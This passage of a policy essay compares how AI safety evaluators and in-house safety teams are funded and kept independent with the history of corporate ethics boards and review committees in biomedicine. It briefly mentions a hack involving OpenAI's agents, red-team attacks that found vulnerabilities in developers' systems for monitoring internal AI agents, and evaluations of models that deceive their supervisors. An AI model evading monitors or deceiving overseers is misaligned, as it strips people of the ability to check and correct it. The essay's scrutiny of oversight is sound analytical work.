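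The case for sequestration is stronger in ethics because the work costs little. The largest corporate gift to one of the world's best-known bioethics institutes was $25,000 a year, and the funding cap for a single Italian trial would cover such a gift for decades. A government or foundation could replace corporate money in academic bioethics at little expense. It could not do the same for an ethicist on a company's staff, because a ban on corporate pay would abolish her job.

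## Who could pay for AI safety work other than the developer

AI developers pay for three kinds of safety work: their own safety teams, tests by outside evaluators, and research at universities and non-profit institutes. University research is the easiest to pay for from a funding pool, because it already runs on grants, as the medical research in Italy did. Outside evaluation also suits a pool fairly well, because an evaluation has a beginning and an end, another team can often repeat it, and the pool's managers can decide who does it.

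Pooled funding is hardly suited to in-house salaries. A pool could pay a safety researcher, but the developer would still decide whether to hire her, what she works on, which systems she can access and whether she keeps her job. Few people would want a charity to pay the engineers who design a carmaker's brakes, and the pool would similarly relieve the developer of a cost that its own product creates.

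### Pools that already pay for safety research

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most capable models. Its *AI Safety Fund* page describes a pool of more than $10 million, which these four companies and several philanthropists set up in October 2023. An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, managed the money at first. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over, so the companies' own association now manages a fund that was supposed to keep them at a distance from the researchers.

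This may not have affected many grants yet. In December 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 recipients, who shared more than $5 million. The fund had asked for proposals in late 2024, while Meridian was still in charge, and received over 100. The announcement describes the review as rigorous but does not name the reviewers.

The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* limited the first grants to researchers the fund had invited and to research on models already deployed. There may have been good security reasons for these limits, but they excluded unreleased models, where a bad result could harm a developer most. The Forum now plans to spend the fund's remaining money on narrowly scoped projects and has not announced a new round of contributions.

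The British government runs a larger pool of funding for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Its AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million, and had raised the total to £27 million by the time it announced the first 60 grants. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, according to Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project*. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also support the project, as do philanthropic funds and public bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia. Researchers can apply for up to £1 million.

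OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the Alignment Project's funding, so the project could survive if OpenAI left. Alignment research also seldom threatens the companies that pay for it. In a statement quoted by Computer Weekly, Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, said the company's support complements its internal alignment work. A better training method from a university can help every developer, so AI companies have a reason to keep paying that companies in the failed medical pools lacked. The Alignment Project is therefore good evidence that AI companies will pay into a government-run pool for research they can use, but weak evidence that they would keep paying for tests that might delay a product.

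### Evaluators and developers' money

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI agents can do and whether their developers can control them, depends mostly on donations. It has taken no funding from AI companies, and it refuses gifts from employees of frontier companies, which build the most advanced models. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, METR's founder described an earlier, looser rule, under which METR was open to gifts from individual employees as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. Even with the stricter rule, METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

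METR does accept free tokens, the units in which developers measure and charge for the use of their models. In 2026 METR investigated a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that involved OpenAI's agents. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026), the inquiry used $400,000 of tokens, on credits that OpenAI paid for. Free tokens don't make METR's staff richer, so they are less worrying than cash. But a developer could make a large inquiry into its own conduct unaffordable by ending the supply. A funding pool could prevent this by buying the tokens at the normal price.

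The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage founded after leaving OpenAI, has a similar policy on donations from companies but a different one on donations from their staff. It accepts credits for using developers' models but no cash from the developers, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* lists several current and former employees of frontier companies among the funders, but no executives, and no donor supplies a majority of the money. METR's rule seems safer, because an employee's gift may come from shares in the company under review. AVERI needs such a rule less for now, since it mainly develops methods and standards for audits and plans only a few pilot audits of its own.

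Other evaluators accept payment from developers. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, charges them market rates where practical, so as not to subsidise them. It caps income from for-profit developers at 10 per cent of its yearly revenue, according to FAR.AI's *We are committed to transparency*.

Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive the people who use or supervise them, sets no such cap in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It generally charges the companies it evaluates the market price. It refuses fees that depend on the outcome, and any grant or investment from those companies outside the evaluation contracts. It also keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. These rules protect the result of a single evaluation quite well, but a developer that dislikes the result can still hire someone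 else for the next one.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares this arrangement to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could try another. Drug companies could do the same with the commercial review boards that Elliott described.

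In January 2026, Apollo became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It raised money from investors to build tools for monitoring AI agents, and is looking for its first customers among the companies that develop or use the most advanced agents (Apollo Research, 2026). A developer could therefore buy Apollo's software while Apollo is evaluating that developer's models. Apollo has reserved one of its three board seats for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and is allowed to put the mission first, but that director can only object to a decision, not block it alone.

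Philanthropists have no AI product to sell, but a small institute can depend heavily on one foundation. Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies AI progress, lists on its *Support us* page a single gift of $22.7 million from the funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Donors may also have stakes in developers. Jaan Tallinn, who gave to the AI Safety Fund, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021.

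*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good. Many of its members regard AI as a grave danger. These ties may affect which questions evaluators ask, though they don't show that any measurement is wrong. Kalkar and colleagues warn that evaluators and staff at frontier companies often share friends, professional networks and ideas about risk, and that the focus on catastrophes has drawn attention away from more common harms.

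| Source of money | Who chooses the recipient | How a developer can withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | The Meridian Institute managed the grants until 2025, and the companies' Forum does so now | By not contributing again |
| Alignment Project | The UK AI Security Institute runs the programme | By not contributing again |
| METR | Donors choose to support it | By ending free tokens; it gives no cash |
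| Apollo Research | The developer that wants an evaluation hires it | By not renewing the contract |
| AVERI | Donors choose to support it | By ending free credits; it gives no cash |

### Proposals for a levy

A levy would make it much harder for a company to withdraw. In the fullest proposal, from Kalkar and colleagues, a legislature would require developers to pay in advance for outside evaluation, on a sliding scale that reflects the complexity of the work. A separate administrator would hold the money, and neither developers nor evaluators would have a role in governing it.

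Evaluators would bid for each job by submitting a plan. The administrator would discard plans from teams without the necessary skills or security, and compare prices only among the rest. The developer could object that an evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but it could not pick a replacement. Evaluators would be paid as they completed agreed stages of work. They would earn the same whether the model passed or failed, and would get no bonus for finding more faults. Part of the fund would pay for repeat tests and incident investigations, which neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto.

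This deals with Rasmussen's problem of the hand-picked adviser, but it gives the power to choose to the administrator, so much depends on who appoints the committee that awards the work. Kalkar and colleagues also have a financial interest, because they work in AI evaluation and such a fund might pay organisations like theirs.

The proposal cites two American precedents. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees towards the government's review of their products. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, public companies pay for the board that oversees their auditors, but this supports only half of the proposal, since each company still chooses and pays its own auditor. The drug fees are a closer match, but Congress has to renew them every five years and the regulator negotiates the terms with industry beforehand, so even a compulsory fee can leave the companies that pay it with some influence.

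The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a milder version. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors and assign them to audits, and companies could choose whether to pay the fee that funds it. Congress might pass this more readily, but it could fail as the voluntary medical pools did, unless customers or insurers insisted that developers take part. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that an independent non-profit run the fund and choose the assessors, with advice from industry and civil society. Outside management would also help with the competition law problems that can arise when rivals pool their money.

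Another possibility is a general tax. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that a tax on the AI sector would give the government steady revenue for overseeing the sector. Even with steady revenue, a government might interrupt the spending, as Italy did when it suspended research grants while drug companies went on paying their levy.

None of this is law. Kalkar and colleagues survey eight enacted or proposed American measures on outside evaluation and do not mention a compulsory pool in any of them. California passed a law in September 2026 under which the state will approve evaluators, but developers need not use one. Illinois goes further and will require large frontier developers, from 2028, to undergo an annual audit by people who are financially independent of frontier companies. If the developer has to hire the auditor itself, it will be hard to say what "financially independent"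 means. Funding the audits through a levy would be one way to make the meaning clear.

A levy need not be large. For example, if developers with a combined annual revenue of $50 billion paid 0.1 per cent of it, the levy would raise $50 million a year. AVERI is mainly a think tank, but its budget gives a rough idea of what a team costs. It was seeking $13 million to cover 14 staff for two years, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). That is $6.5 million a year, so the levy would support seven such teams. If each team also bought tokens for five investigations as large as METR's, it would cost $8.5 million a year, and the levy would support five teams.

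METR alone raised commitments of more than $50 million in half a year, though donors may pay them over a longer period. The main benefits of a levy would therefore be that funding would continue after an unwelcome finding, and that someone other than a developer or a donor would decide who received it.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

A developer can also set resources aside for its own safety team. In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems far more capable than themselves. OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. This may have been more valuable than salaries, because researchers who cannot run large models can do few of the experiments that matter.

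The promise was based on the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the team's share of the company's total would shrink as OpenAI acquired more chips. OpenAI published neither that total nor a yearly schedule, so outsiders could not work out how much the team was due at any given time.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". That month, Fortune cited people familiar with the team's work who said that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and that the team's allocation never came close to 20 per cent. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups.

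The team had no contract it could enforce against its employer, and no outside body had the right to inspect the accounts. The genome project's ethics programme had a much firmer claim to its share, based on a law and a public budget. A developer could get closer to this by promising a fixed number of chip-hours each quarter in a contract with an outside trustee, who could publish any shortfall and go to court over it.

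Meta has done something similar with cash. Kalkar and colleagues describe the irrevocable trust that funds its Oversight Board, an external body that hears appeals against decisions to remove or keep posts on Meta's platforms. Meta initially put in $130 million to cover six years, and the trustees must consent before a board member's contract ends early. Meta cannot take this money back, but the board still relies on Meta to add more. An AI developer's safety team would likewise depend on the developer for more money once a fixed funding commitment ran out.

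### Shares

Neither a pool nor a levy would change safety staff's shareholdings in the developer. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. At that price, a safety researcher with 10,000 shares would hold $830,000 in stock. If she advised the company to delay a model, the company agreed, and the share price fell by 5 per cent, she would lose $41,500. The 5 per cent is an assumption, and most safety advice would not move the price at all, but the advice that could move it matters most.

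Shares can also give her a reason to be careful, because a serious accident might lower their price far more than a delay would. But this incentive is only partial, because shareholders would bear a small part of the harm that a dangerous model did to everyone else, and the cost of a delay is immediate, whereas the accident may never happen.

Some people at AI companies think that owning shares in their employer affects their judgement much less than their colleagues' opinions or the wish to keep a good job. They may be right, though people are poor judges of what influences them. Either way, a company can change how it pays a researcher much more easily than it can change the influence of her friendships at work.

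There are four main remedies:

- **A blind trust.** The researcher hands her shares to a trustee, who buys and sells without telling her. This works well for a politician with a varied portfolio. A researcher who puts in 10,000 Anthropic shares knows exactly what the trust holds until the trustee sells them, so the trustee would have to sell quickly. Each new grant of shares would start the problem again.
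- **A fixed selling schedule.** She agrees in advance to sell a set number of shares on set dates, as many American executives do to avoid accusations of insider trading. This stops her from selling just before she delivers a damaging report. It reduces her exposure only slowly. If she sold 1,250 shares a quarter, she would still hold 5,000 after a year, and the same fall from $83 would cost her $20,750.
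- **Recusal.** Anyone with a financial interest stays out of the decision. Apollo can do this because it has other staff to send. A developer that pays most of its staff partly in shares might have nobody left who understood the model.
- **Pay not tied to shares.** The company pays safety staff the same amount in cash. This removes the interest most completely, provided that it doesn't bring it back through bonuses linked to revenue or the share price.

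If a developer withheld shares from safety staff without making up the difference in cash, it would pay them less than colleagues who make models more capable, and good researchers would have a reason to switch to that work. Even if the cash matched the shares' value, researchers would give up the chance of a large gain, which some plan to donate. Donating shares reduces the personal benefit but does not remove the conflict of interest, because a donor who cares about the charity's cause still wants the share price to be high when the charity sells.

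There is little public evidence that any AI developer uses these remedies to protect the judgement of its safety staff. The clearest rules apply to outsiders, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which Brundage wrote with co-authors from dozens of organisations, would apply a similar standard to all outside auditors. It says they should be free from commercial influence and notes that such requirements are standard in financial auditing. An employee who writes the risk assessment that a release depends on can have a larger stake in the result than any auditor. A developer could reasonably start by paying the few people who sign those assessments wholly in cash, which would cost far less than changing the pay of every safety researcher.

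### The case for keeping safety staff inside

The strongest practical objection to outside funding is that safety staff need to be insiders. They see a model while the company is still training it, hear about odd behaviour from colleagues and can often fix a fault before anybody writes a report. An outsider who receives the finished model may have missed the stage when the problem arose. Apollo Research argued in September 2026 that tests of a final version could not have caught incidents like the Hugging Face hack, which began much earlier in development. It concluded that outside evaluators need the same access as employees for their testing to be useful.

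Apollo sells evaluations, so it gains if developers accept this argument, but the argument is still good. It shows that evaluators need inside access, but not that the developer has to pay them. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. That autumn a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, did the same at OpenAI, with similar results. METR's donors can therefore pay for work that requires inside access.

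These visits were short, and the developers had agreed to them. A visiting inspector will not be there for the hundreds of small decisions that shape a model over a year. It therefore makes sense for developers to keep paying the people who build safeguards, and for a pool to pay the people who judge whether those safeguards are good enough.

The pool would have to pay evaluators well. If the levy funded salaries much lower than what developers pay, many evaluators would leave for the companies they were supposed to check. Barnes wrote that METR's work depended mainly on hiring excellent researchers and engineers, and that "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies made this harder. Government salaries would probably be too low. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the body overseeing evaluators might be better outside government, partly to avoid its caps on pay.

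## Outside ethics boards and published review in biomedicine

A reviewer paid from a neutral pool can still achieve little if the institution she reviews controls the review. The institution may appoint the reviewers, set their questions, decide what they see, ignore their advice and stop them from publishing it. Biomedicine has tried many forms of outside review, and in most of them the institution gave up some of these powers and kept others.

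### Three company boards

Brian (2012), in *Assessing Corporate Bioethics*, interviewed members of ethics boards at three companies and the executives who dealt with them. She was unable to attend any meetings and had little access to the boards' records, so most of her evidence about what the boards achieved comes from people with a stake in them.

In the 1990s, SmithKline Beecham, a large drug company that later became part of GlaxoSmithKline, had a board of ten eminent scholars and doctors who discussed broad trends in science, such as the spread of genetic testing. Advanced Cell Technology, a small biotechnology company, set up a board to oversee its research on human embryos and stem cells. Eli Lilly's committee, which dates from 1999, advises the company's researchers. It consists mainly of senior employees, with two outside ethicists, so its review is only partly external.

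| | SmithKline Beecham | Advanced Cell Technology | Eli Lilly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the members | The head of research | The chief executive and the board's chair | The company |
| Who set the questions | The head of research | The company and the board | Mostly staff who wanted advice |
| What members saw | Little about the company's own projects | Research plans at first, finished papers later | Confidential research plans |
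| Whether the company had to follow advice | No, and the board seldom gave any | No | No |
| What became public | Nothing about the board, though members wrote about the issues | Whatever members chose to write, except technical secrets | Very little of the advice |

### Choosing the members and the questions

George Poste, SmithKline Beecham's head of research, picked the members of its ethics board himself. They included the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin and David Weatherall, an authority on inherited blood disorders. One member told Brian that a range of professions mattered more than a range of opinions. Another recalled that nobody on the board held an extreme view, such as opposition to all embryo research.

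Advanced Cell Technology also left out people who opposed embryo research in principle. A board member compared this to animal research committees, which have no use for someone who would reject every experiment. That is reasonable if the board's job is to advise on how to do the research well, but the board's approval is then not a judgment on whether the company should work on embryos at all. Michael West, the chief executive who set up the board, said of ethics panels that "it all depends on who you pick". Critics took this as a confession, while Brian thinks West was stating the obvious. Both can be right, since West was describing the hand-picking that worried Rasmussen.

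Lilly's two outside ethicists, Tom Beauchamp and Robert Levine, came to the committee through an earlier consulting job for the company. In 1996 the Wall Street Journal had reported that Lilly was testing new drugs on homeless men who drank heavily, and Lilly hired four consultants to investigate. Before starting, they negotiated the right to publish their general conclusions, and in return they kept the details of Lilly's operation for a private 80-page report. In their published paper, they found no ethical justification for excluding all homeless people from trials. Soon after receiving the private report, Lilly invited Beauchamp and Levine to become regular advisers. They may not have softened their findings to get the invitation, but if a company can offer reviewers more work after reading their report, the next team has some incentive to soften its own.

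Control of the agenda probably mattered more than control of the membership. In the late 1990s SmithKline Beecham enforced its patent rights on a genetic test for haemochromatosis, a common disorder in which the body does not handle iron properly. By one estimate, the patents cut the number of laboratories offering the test by 30 per cent. The board discussed patents in general, and some members argued for narrower ones, but none of them remembered discussing this case.

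Lilly's committee dealt only with research and had no role in marketing, so it had no occasion to object when the company promoted the antipsychotic drug Zyprexa for unapproved uses. During the committee's first decade, Lilly received what was then the largest criminal fine in American history for that promotion. Beauchamp told Brian that most of the ethical conflicts were about marketing and that he regretted not being able to raise them.

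### What members saw and what changed

SmithKline Beecham's ethics board met three times a year, for two days at a time. Its members depended on Poste and his scientists for everything they knew about the company, and one member felt sure that nobody told them about commercially important research. Neither the members nor the executives claimed that the board had changed a research decision.

The company may instead have influenced the board's members. One member thought the company gained most when eminent people came to know its thinking and could "reflect a more sophisticated industry viewpoint" in their own writing and teaching. Poste wanted influential scholars to take the role of industry seriously. The company never publicised the board, even when members suggested it, so Elliott's comparison of ethicists to show dogs, which was about public display, does not fit this case. But a company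 can also benefit from the goodwill of respected scholars whose readers don't know it pays them.

Advanced Cell Technology's board had more influence, at least at first. West says he wanted to give it a veto, but his lawyers advised that this would breach the company's duty to its shareholders. He gave members the "power of the pen" instead. They could see what the company was doing and, if they disagreed, denounce it in a newspaper. Confidentiality agreements covered only technical secrets.

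Board members described several occasions when the company changed or delayed research on their advice. According to West, the company once waited 18 months while the board designed a consent process for women donating eggs. The company's lawyer wanted donors to waive any claim to commercial benefits from the research. Federal rules on human research prohibit such waivers, but the lawyer argued that the rules did not bind a private company. The board insisted that the ethical reason for the prohibition still applied.

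One member, Glenn McGee, had already resigned in October 2000, complaining that the company had not told him about its animal cloning and was using the board to justify controversial work. West later apologised for not informing every member, but said the chair, Ronald Green, had known. McGee had never attended a meeting, which weakens his complaint.

After West left, the company consulted the board less often and later in its research. Members could still write whatever they liked, but they typically received a paper only when it was in press or about to go to a journal, too late to object to the experiments. By the time of Brian's interviews, members had not written publicly about their work for the company in over five years, apart from an occasional opinion piece.

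The board did not see the company's publicity either. In 2006 the journal Nature said in a press release that the company had produced stem cells without destroying embryos, although the article itself made clear that the experiment had destroyed them. Soon afterwards, Green defended his own remarks about the work before an angry Senate committee. Because an outside reviewer's name is associated with the company, her reputation can suffer from a statement about its work that she had no chance to correct.

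At Lilly, members had much better access because most of them worked there. They wrote a company policy on stem cell research, which several people described to Brian as the committee's main success. But the chief medical officer could not say whether the policy had changed anything, because Lilly did very little stem cell research and most of the people doing it had helped to write the policy.

### Brian's argument about authority

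Brian argues that critics of company ethics boards focus too much on fees and secrecy and overlook who gives a board its authority, whose values its members represent, and what happens when companies themselves settle ethical questions that public bodies used to debate.

The case of Advanced Cell Technology's ethics board supports her view on fees. The members set their own pay at $200 a day plus travel, and several refused even that. Their strong belief that stem cells would cure diseases was a far more likely source of bias than the money, so a ban on company pay would hardly have changed their advice.

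All three boards also depended on individual executives for their authority. SmithKline Beecham's board ended when Poste left after the merger. Advanced Cell Technology's board lost much of its influence after West left, and Lilly's grew when a new executive took charge of it. A board that depends on a sympathetic executive is most likely to disappear when the company changes direction, which may be when the company most needs advice.

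Brian is less convincing on secrecy. She thinks it is more productive to ask how hidden deliberations affect the world than to keep demanding access, though she doesn't defend secrecy outright. Outsiders can hardly judge the effect of advice they can't read. Her own research ran into this problem. A decade after SmithKline Beecham's board closed, executives told her that its members would break their confidentiality agreements by talking to her, but some members could not remember signing one. She had to get permission from GlaxoSmithKline's lawyers.

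### Lilly's published record

Lilly was probably the first drug company to publish figures on its ethics advice. *A Pharmaceutical Bioethics Consultation Service*, by Van Campen, Allen and colleagues, reports 189 consultations between 2008 and 2013. In an invented example of the questions staff asked, a team is testing an antidepressant against a placebo in children aged 7 to 11. Recruitment is slow in the United States and France, and the team wonders whether to add clinics in Indonesia.

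From 2009, the service sorted questions into four tiers. A single adviser could answer the simplest by email, while the most complex went to the full committee, including the two outside ethicists.

| | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations | 5 | 17 | 12 | 46 | 58 | 51 |
| Average days to give advice | 35.3 | 23.1 | 10.4 | 6.8 | 4.8 | 7.1 |
| Share in the tier that included outside ethicists | 20% | 24% | 0% | 7% | 3% | 2% |

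The service became much faster and busier, but company employees handled nearly all the additional cases. Judging by the percentages, the outside ethicists took part in about 11 of the 189 cases, and no more than four in any year. This may have been a sensible use of their time, since many questions were routine, but it meant that Lilly's employees decided which questions an outsider would hear.

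The head of Lilly's programme had told Brian that staff were taking the committee seriously if they asked whether to do something at all, and not only how to do it. In 2013, 82 per cent of consultations included a question about whether to do something.

Nobody systematically checked whether staff followed the advice, because the service was purely advisory. A survey suggested that the people who had asked for advice found the service helpful and responsive. Satisfaction is a poor measure of an ethics service, however, because a team advised to cancel its trial may well be less pleased than one advised that it can go ahead. Van Campen and colleagues, who all worked for Lilly or had retired from it, published the general topics of the consultations but not the questions or the advice. Readers can therefore see how much the service was used, but not whether it ever gave Lilly unwelcome advice.

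### The New York University committee

An outside committee had a clearer effect when a company gave it a narrow task and agreed in advance to be guided by its advice. In 2015 Janssen, part of Johnson & Johnson, was short of daratumumab, an experimental drug for multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. Doctors were requesting it for compassionate use, meaning for patients who had run out of approved treatments and could not join a trial. Janssen asked the medical ethics division at New York University to form a committee to advise on who should get it.

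The committee had ten members from five countries, including doctors, ethicists and patient representatives. Arthur Caplan chaired it without pay or a vote. Years earlier, Elliott had listed him as an adviser to other companies. Members rejected a lottery, which would have ignored how likely each patient was to benefit, and a queue, which would have favoured patients with well-informed doctors. They gave priority to patients whom the drug was likely to help and unlikely to harm. If there still wasn't enough of the drug, they could consider a large difference in age, or whether someone else depended entirely on the patient.

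Janssen screened the requests first. Johnson & Johnson's *The Compassionate Use Advisory Committee* lists reasons for turning requests away at this stage, including an unfavourable balance of benefit and risk, missing information, and the availability of a trial or an approved treatment. The remaining requests went to the committee without the patient's name, country, race or sex. Three members voted each week, one from each of the three backgrounds. Their names were announced only the day before, so that interested parties had little time to lobby them.

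The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the committee reviewed 76 requests from the United States and recommended approving 60, or 79 per cent, reaching each decision within five days. Janssen approved all 60. Twice during the pilot, the committee voted no but said certain further information would change its decision. Janssen obtained the information and supplied the drug.

This is an excellent record of compliance, but Janssen gave up little by following the advice. If the committee refused one patient, the dose could go to another, and no product was at risk. Janssen also controlled some of the evidence. The committee repeatedly asked how its patients had fared, but the company could offer only the number of repeat orders, a rough sign of how many were still alive. Members therefore could not tell whether their criteria had picked the right people.

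NYU Langone Health's *Section of Medical Ethics Compassionate Use Advisory Committee* states that Johnson & Johnson pays the university to organise and staff the committee. But the university treats the work as research, so members are free to publish. They have described the pilot's weaknesses in print, including that information on patients was missing and that a small number of doctors had sent most of the requests. The committee has since worked on other kinds of drugs, and it now advises on related issues at the request of Johnson & Johnson, which therefore still chooses the questions.

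### Committees whose approval is compulsory

Janssen could legally have ignored its committee, but under American rules a hospital or university may not go ahead with a study that its research ethics committee has rejected. Its officials may still stop a study that the committee has approved. The committee must have at least five members, including one who is not a scientist and one with no other tie to the institution. A member with a conflicting interest in a study may answer questions about it but may not help decide on it.

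That last rule would not have stopped the psychiatrists on Elliott's committee from voting on other people's placebo trials, even though they ran similar trials themselves. An institution cannot overrule a committee, but it can usually replace the members, as Elliott's hospital did.

Commercial committees, which charge for each review, have similar weaknesses. In 2001 Elliott reported that companies were placing 60 per cent of their trials with for-profit research firms, which could in turn hire a for-profit committee. He cited Trudo Lemmens, a lawyer and bioethicist at the University of Toronto who had studied these committees. Lemmens pointed out that members typically had no guaranteed term, so the committee's owners could dismiss someone who kept objecting to customers' trials. Fixed terms would be a simple remedy for this, but owners would still want to keep customers.

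Lemmens also warned of committee shopping, in which a company looks for the most lenient committee. One possible remedy is to make applicants disclose any earlier refusals. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considered such a rule in 2002 but dropped it in 2006, after comments suggesting that shopping was too rare to justify one. Applicants did not have to say where else they had applied, however, so it is hard to see how anyone could know how common shopping was.

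In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, showed how easily a company could shop for a committee that would approve its study. GAO investigators invented a medical device company and a study of a gel that surgeons would pour into patients' abdomens after operations to reduce scarring. They sent the plan to three commercial committees. Two rejected it because of the danger to patients but had no way to warn the third, Coast IRB, which approved it unanimously. The investigators also advertised a fictitious committee, and a real research company asked it to approve a trial involving invasive surgery.

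Coast closed later that year. A test of three committees cannot show how common such failures are, and GAO did not send the plan to any hospital or university committees for comparison. Two of the three commercial committees rejected the plan. But a company determined to run the study needed only one approval, so it could go ahead if a single committee was careless.

Defenders of commercial committees say that paid reviewers are quicker and more thorough than volunteers. They can also reply that hospital committees have a financial interest of their own. Even Elliott conceded that the evidence doesn't contradict them.

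The defence that commercial committees perform no worse may be true, but no one has properly tested it. When GAO returned to the subject in 2023, it found that federal agencies inspected few committees of any kind and had not worked out how to measure whether committees protected the people in the studies. Commercial committees' share of reviews of experimental drug research had meanwhile risen from 25 per cent in 2012 to 48 per cent in 2021.

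### Who controls publication

A research ethics committee judges a study before it begins. A sponsor that dislikes the results may still be able to suppress them, depending on its contract with the researchers.

At the National Academies workshop on research sponsors, the cardiologist Rita Redberg described a study at her university, the University of California, San Francisco. Millions of people take the hormone levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid. The maker of Synthroid, the leading brand, paid the pharmacist Betty Dong to compare it with cheaper versions, and she found them equivalent. The Journal of the American Medical Association accepted her paper, but her contract barred her from publishing without the company's written consent. The company refused, and she withdrew the paper in January 1995, shortly before it was due to appear. It came out in 1997, after press coverage and pressure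 from the FDA.

During those two years, doctors and patients kept choosing an expensive drug without evidence that a cheaper one would suffice. Independent reviewers had already judged the paper fit to publish, but a contract clause kept it from being published.

The University of California has since banned contracts that give a funder control over publication. Olivieri had no such rule to protect her when she went public about a drug's risks in Toronto, against the terms of her contract. A ban protects researchers better than advice to read contracts carefully, because someone who needs a grant is in a poor position to bargain. It also stops a sponsor from taking the study to a more compliant colleague at the same university. But as Redberg noted, not every institution has a ban, and a sponsor can still go elsewhere.

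The Institute of Medicine's *Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and Practice* (2009) reviewed evidence of forms of publication control that are less visible than complete suppression. In a 1995 survey of life scientists, 14 per cent of those with industry funding said their research had produced trade secrets, compared with 5 per cent of those without it. Some of this secrecy may have been ordinary caution before a patent application. The failure to publish trials that companies had submitted to the FDA for drug approval is harder to excuse. More than half remained unpublished over five years after approval, and those with statistically favourable results were almost twice as likely to be published as the others.

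A researcher who is free to publish may also be unable to check her own results. In some company-funded trials, the investigators lacked full access to the data and relied on the company's statisticians. According to the Institute of Medicine, some journals responded by refusing industry-funded studies unless the investigators had full access and someone independent of the sponsor had repeated the analysis. Many universities also began to demand access to the data in their contracts.

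The company boards faced a related trade-off between access and freedom to publish. A member of SmithKline Beecham's board told Brian that he would never have agreed to show the company his writing before publication, but he also doubted that the company had told him any secrets. Lilly's committee saw confidential plans and published almost nothing about them. The New York committee had both access and freedom to publish, perhaps because an honest account of how it shared out a scarce drug could do Janssen little commercial harm.

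### How the cancer agency handles conflicted experts

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, avoids this trade-off by relying on evidence that is already public. It assesses whether substances such as food additives, pesticides and industrial chemicals can cause cancer. A manufacturer that expects an unfavorable conclusion therefore cannot withdraw access to the evidence or invoke a confidentiality agreement.

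The agency also prevents the companies concerned from controlling which substances are reviewed, who reviews them and what the reviewers decide. Anyone may nominate a substance, and an advisory group of scientists recommends priorities. The agency's staff then choose a working group of experts and publish their names before the group meets. Manufacturers can send observers, who have no part in the decision.

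Experts with a conflict of interest attend only as invited specialists, who answer questions but take no part in drawing the conclusions. This is stricter than asking them to declare an interest and trusting everyone to allow for it. A persuasive specialist can still influence the conclusions by shaping the discussion.

The editor of The Lancet Oncology, which publishes a summary of each meeting's findings, reports participants' conflicts of interest independently of the agency. In 2015, the summary of a meeting on the weedkiller glyphosate disclosed that one invited specialist, Christopher Portier, received a part-time salary from an environmental campaign group. The rules therefore apply to critics of industry as well as to its employees. Independent reporting is useful because an agency that has spent months assembling a panel has some reason to overlook a member's conflict discovered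 late in the process.

No government has to act on the agency's conclusions, which concern whether a substance can cause cancer, not how much risk people run at typical levels of exposure. The working group classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic to humans. Monsanto, which sold the best-known glyphosate weedkiller, attacked the finding, and the US Environmental Protection Agency later reached a different conclusion, but neither could prevent the finding from being published.

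## Outside reviewers at AI companies and control over what they publish

AI companies appointed outside ethics boards for years before they let outsiders examine their unreleased models. These boards resembled the ones at drug companies. Members could advise, and some could publish, but the company decided what to do.

### Three early boards

DeepMind, the London AI company that Google owns, appointed a panel of Independent Reviewers in 2016 to examine its work with British hospitals. The panel spent its own budget on legal advice and security tests, and published reports in 2017 and 2018. In the second report, the reviewers examined how DeepMind's health business would make money and how separate it was from Google, and warned against the company gaining excessive monopoly power. In November 2018 DeepMind announced that the team behind its hospital app would move to Google, and the panel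 ended. DeepMind had given the reviewers money and freedom to publish, but kept the power to choose them and to reorganise the business they were reviewing. SmithKline Beecham's ethics board similarly ended after a merger.

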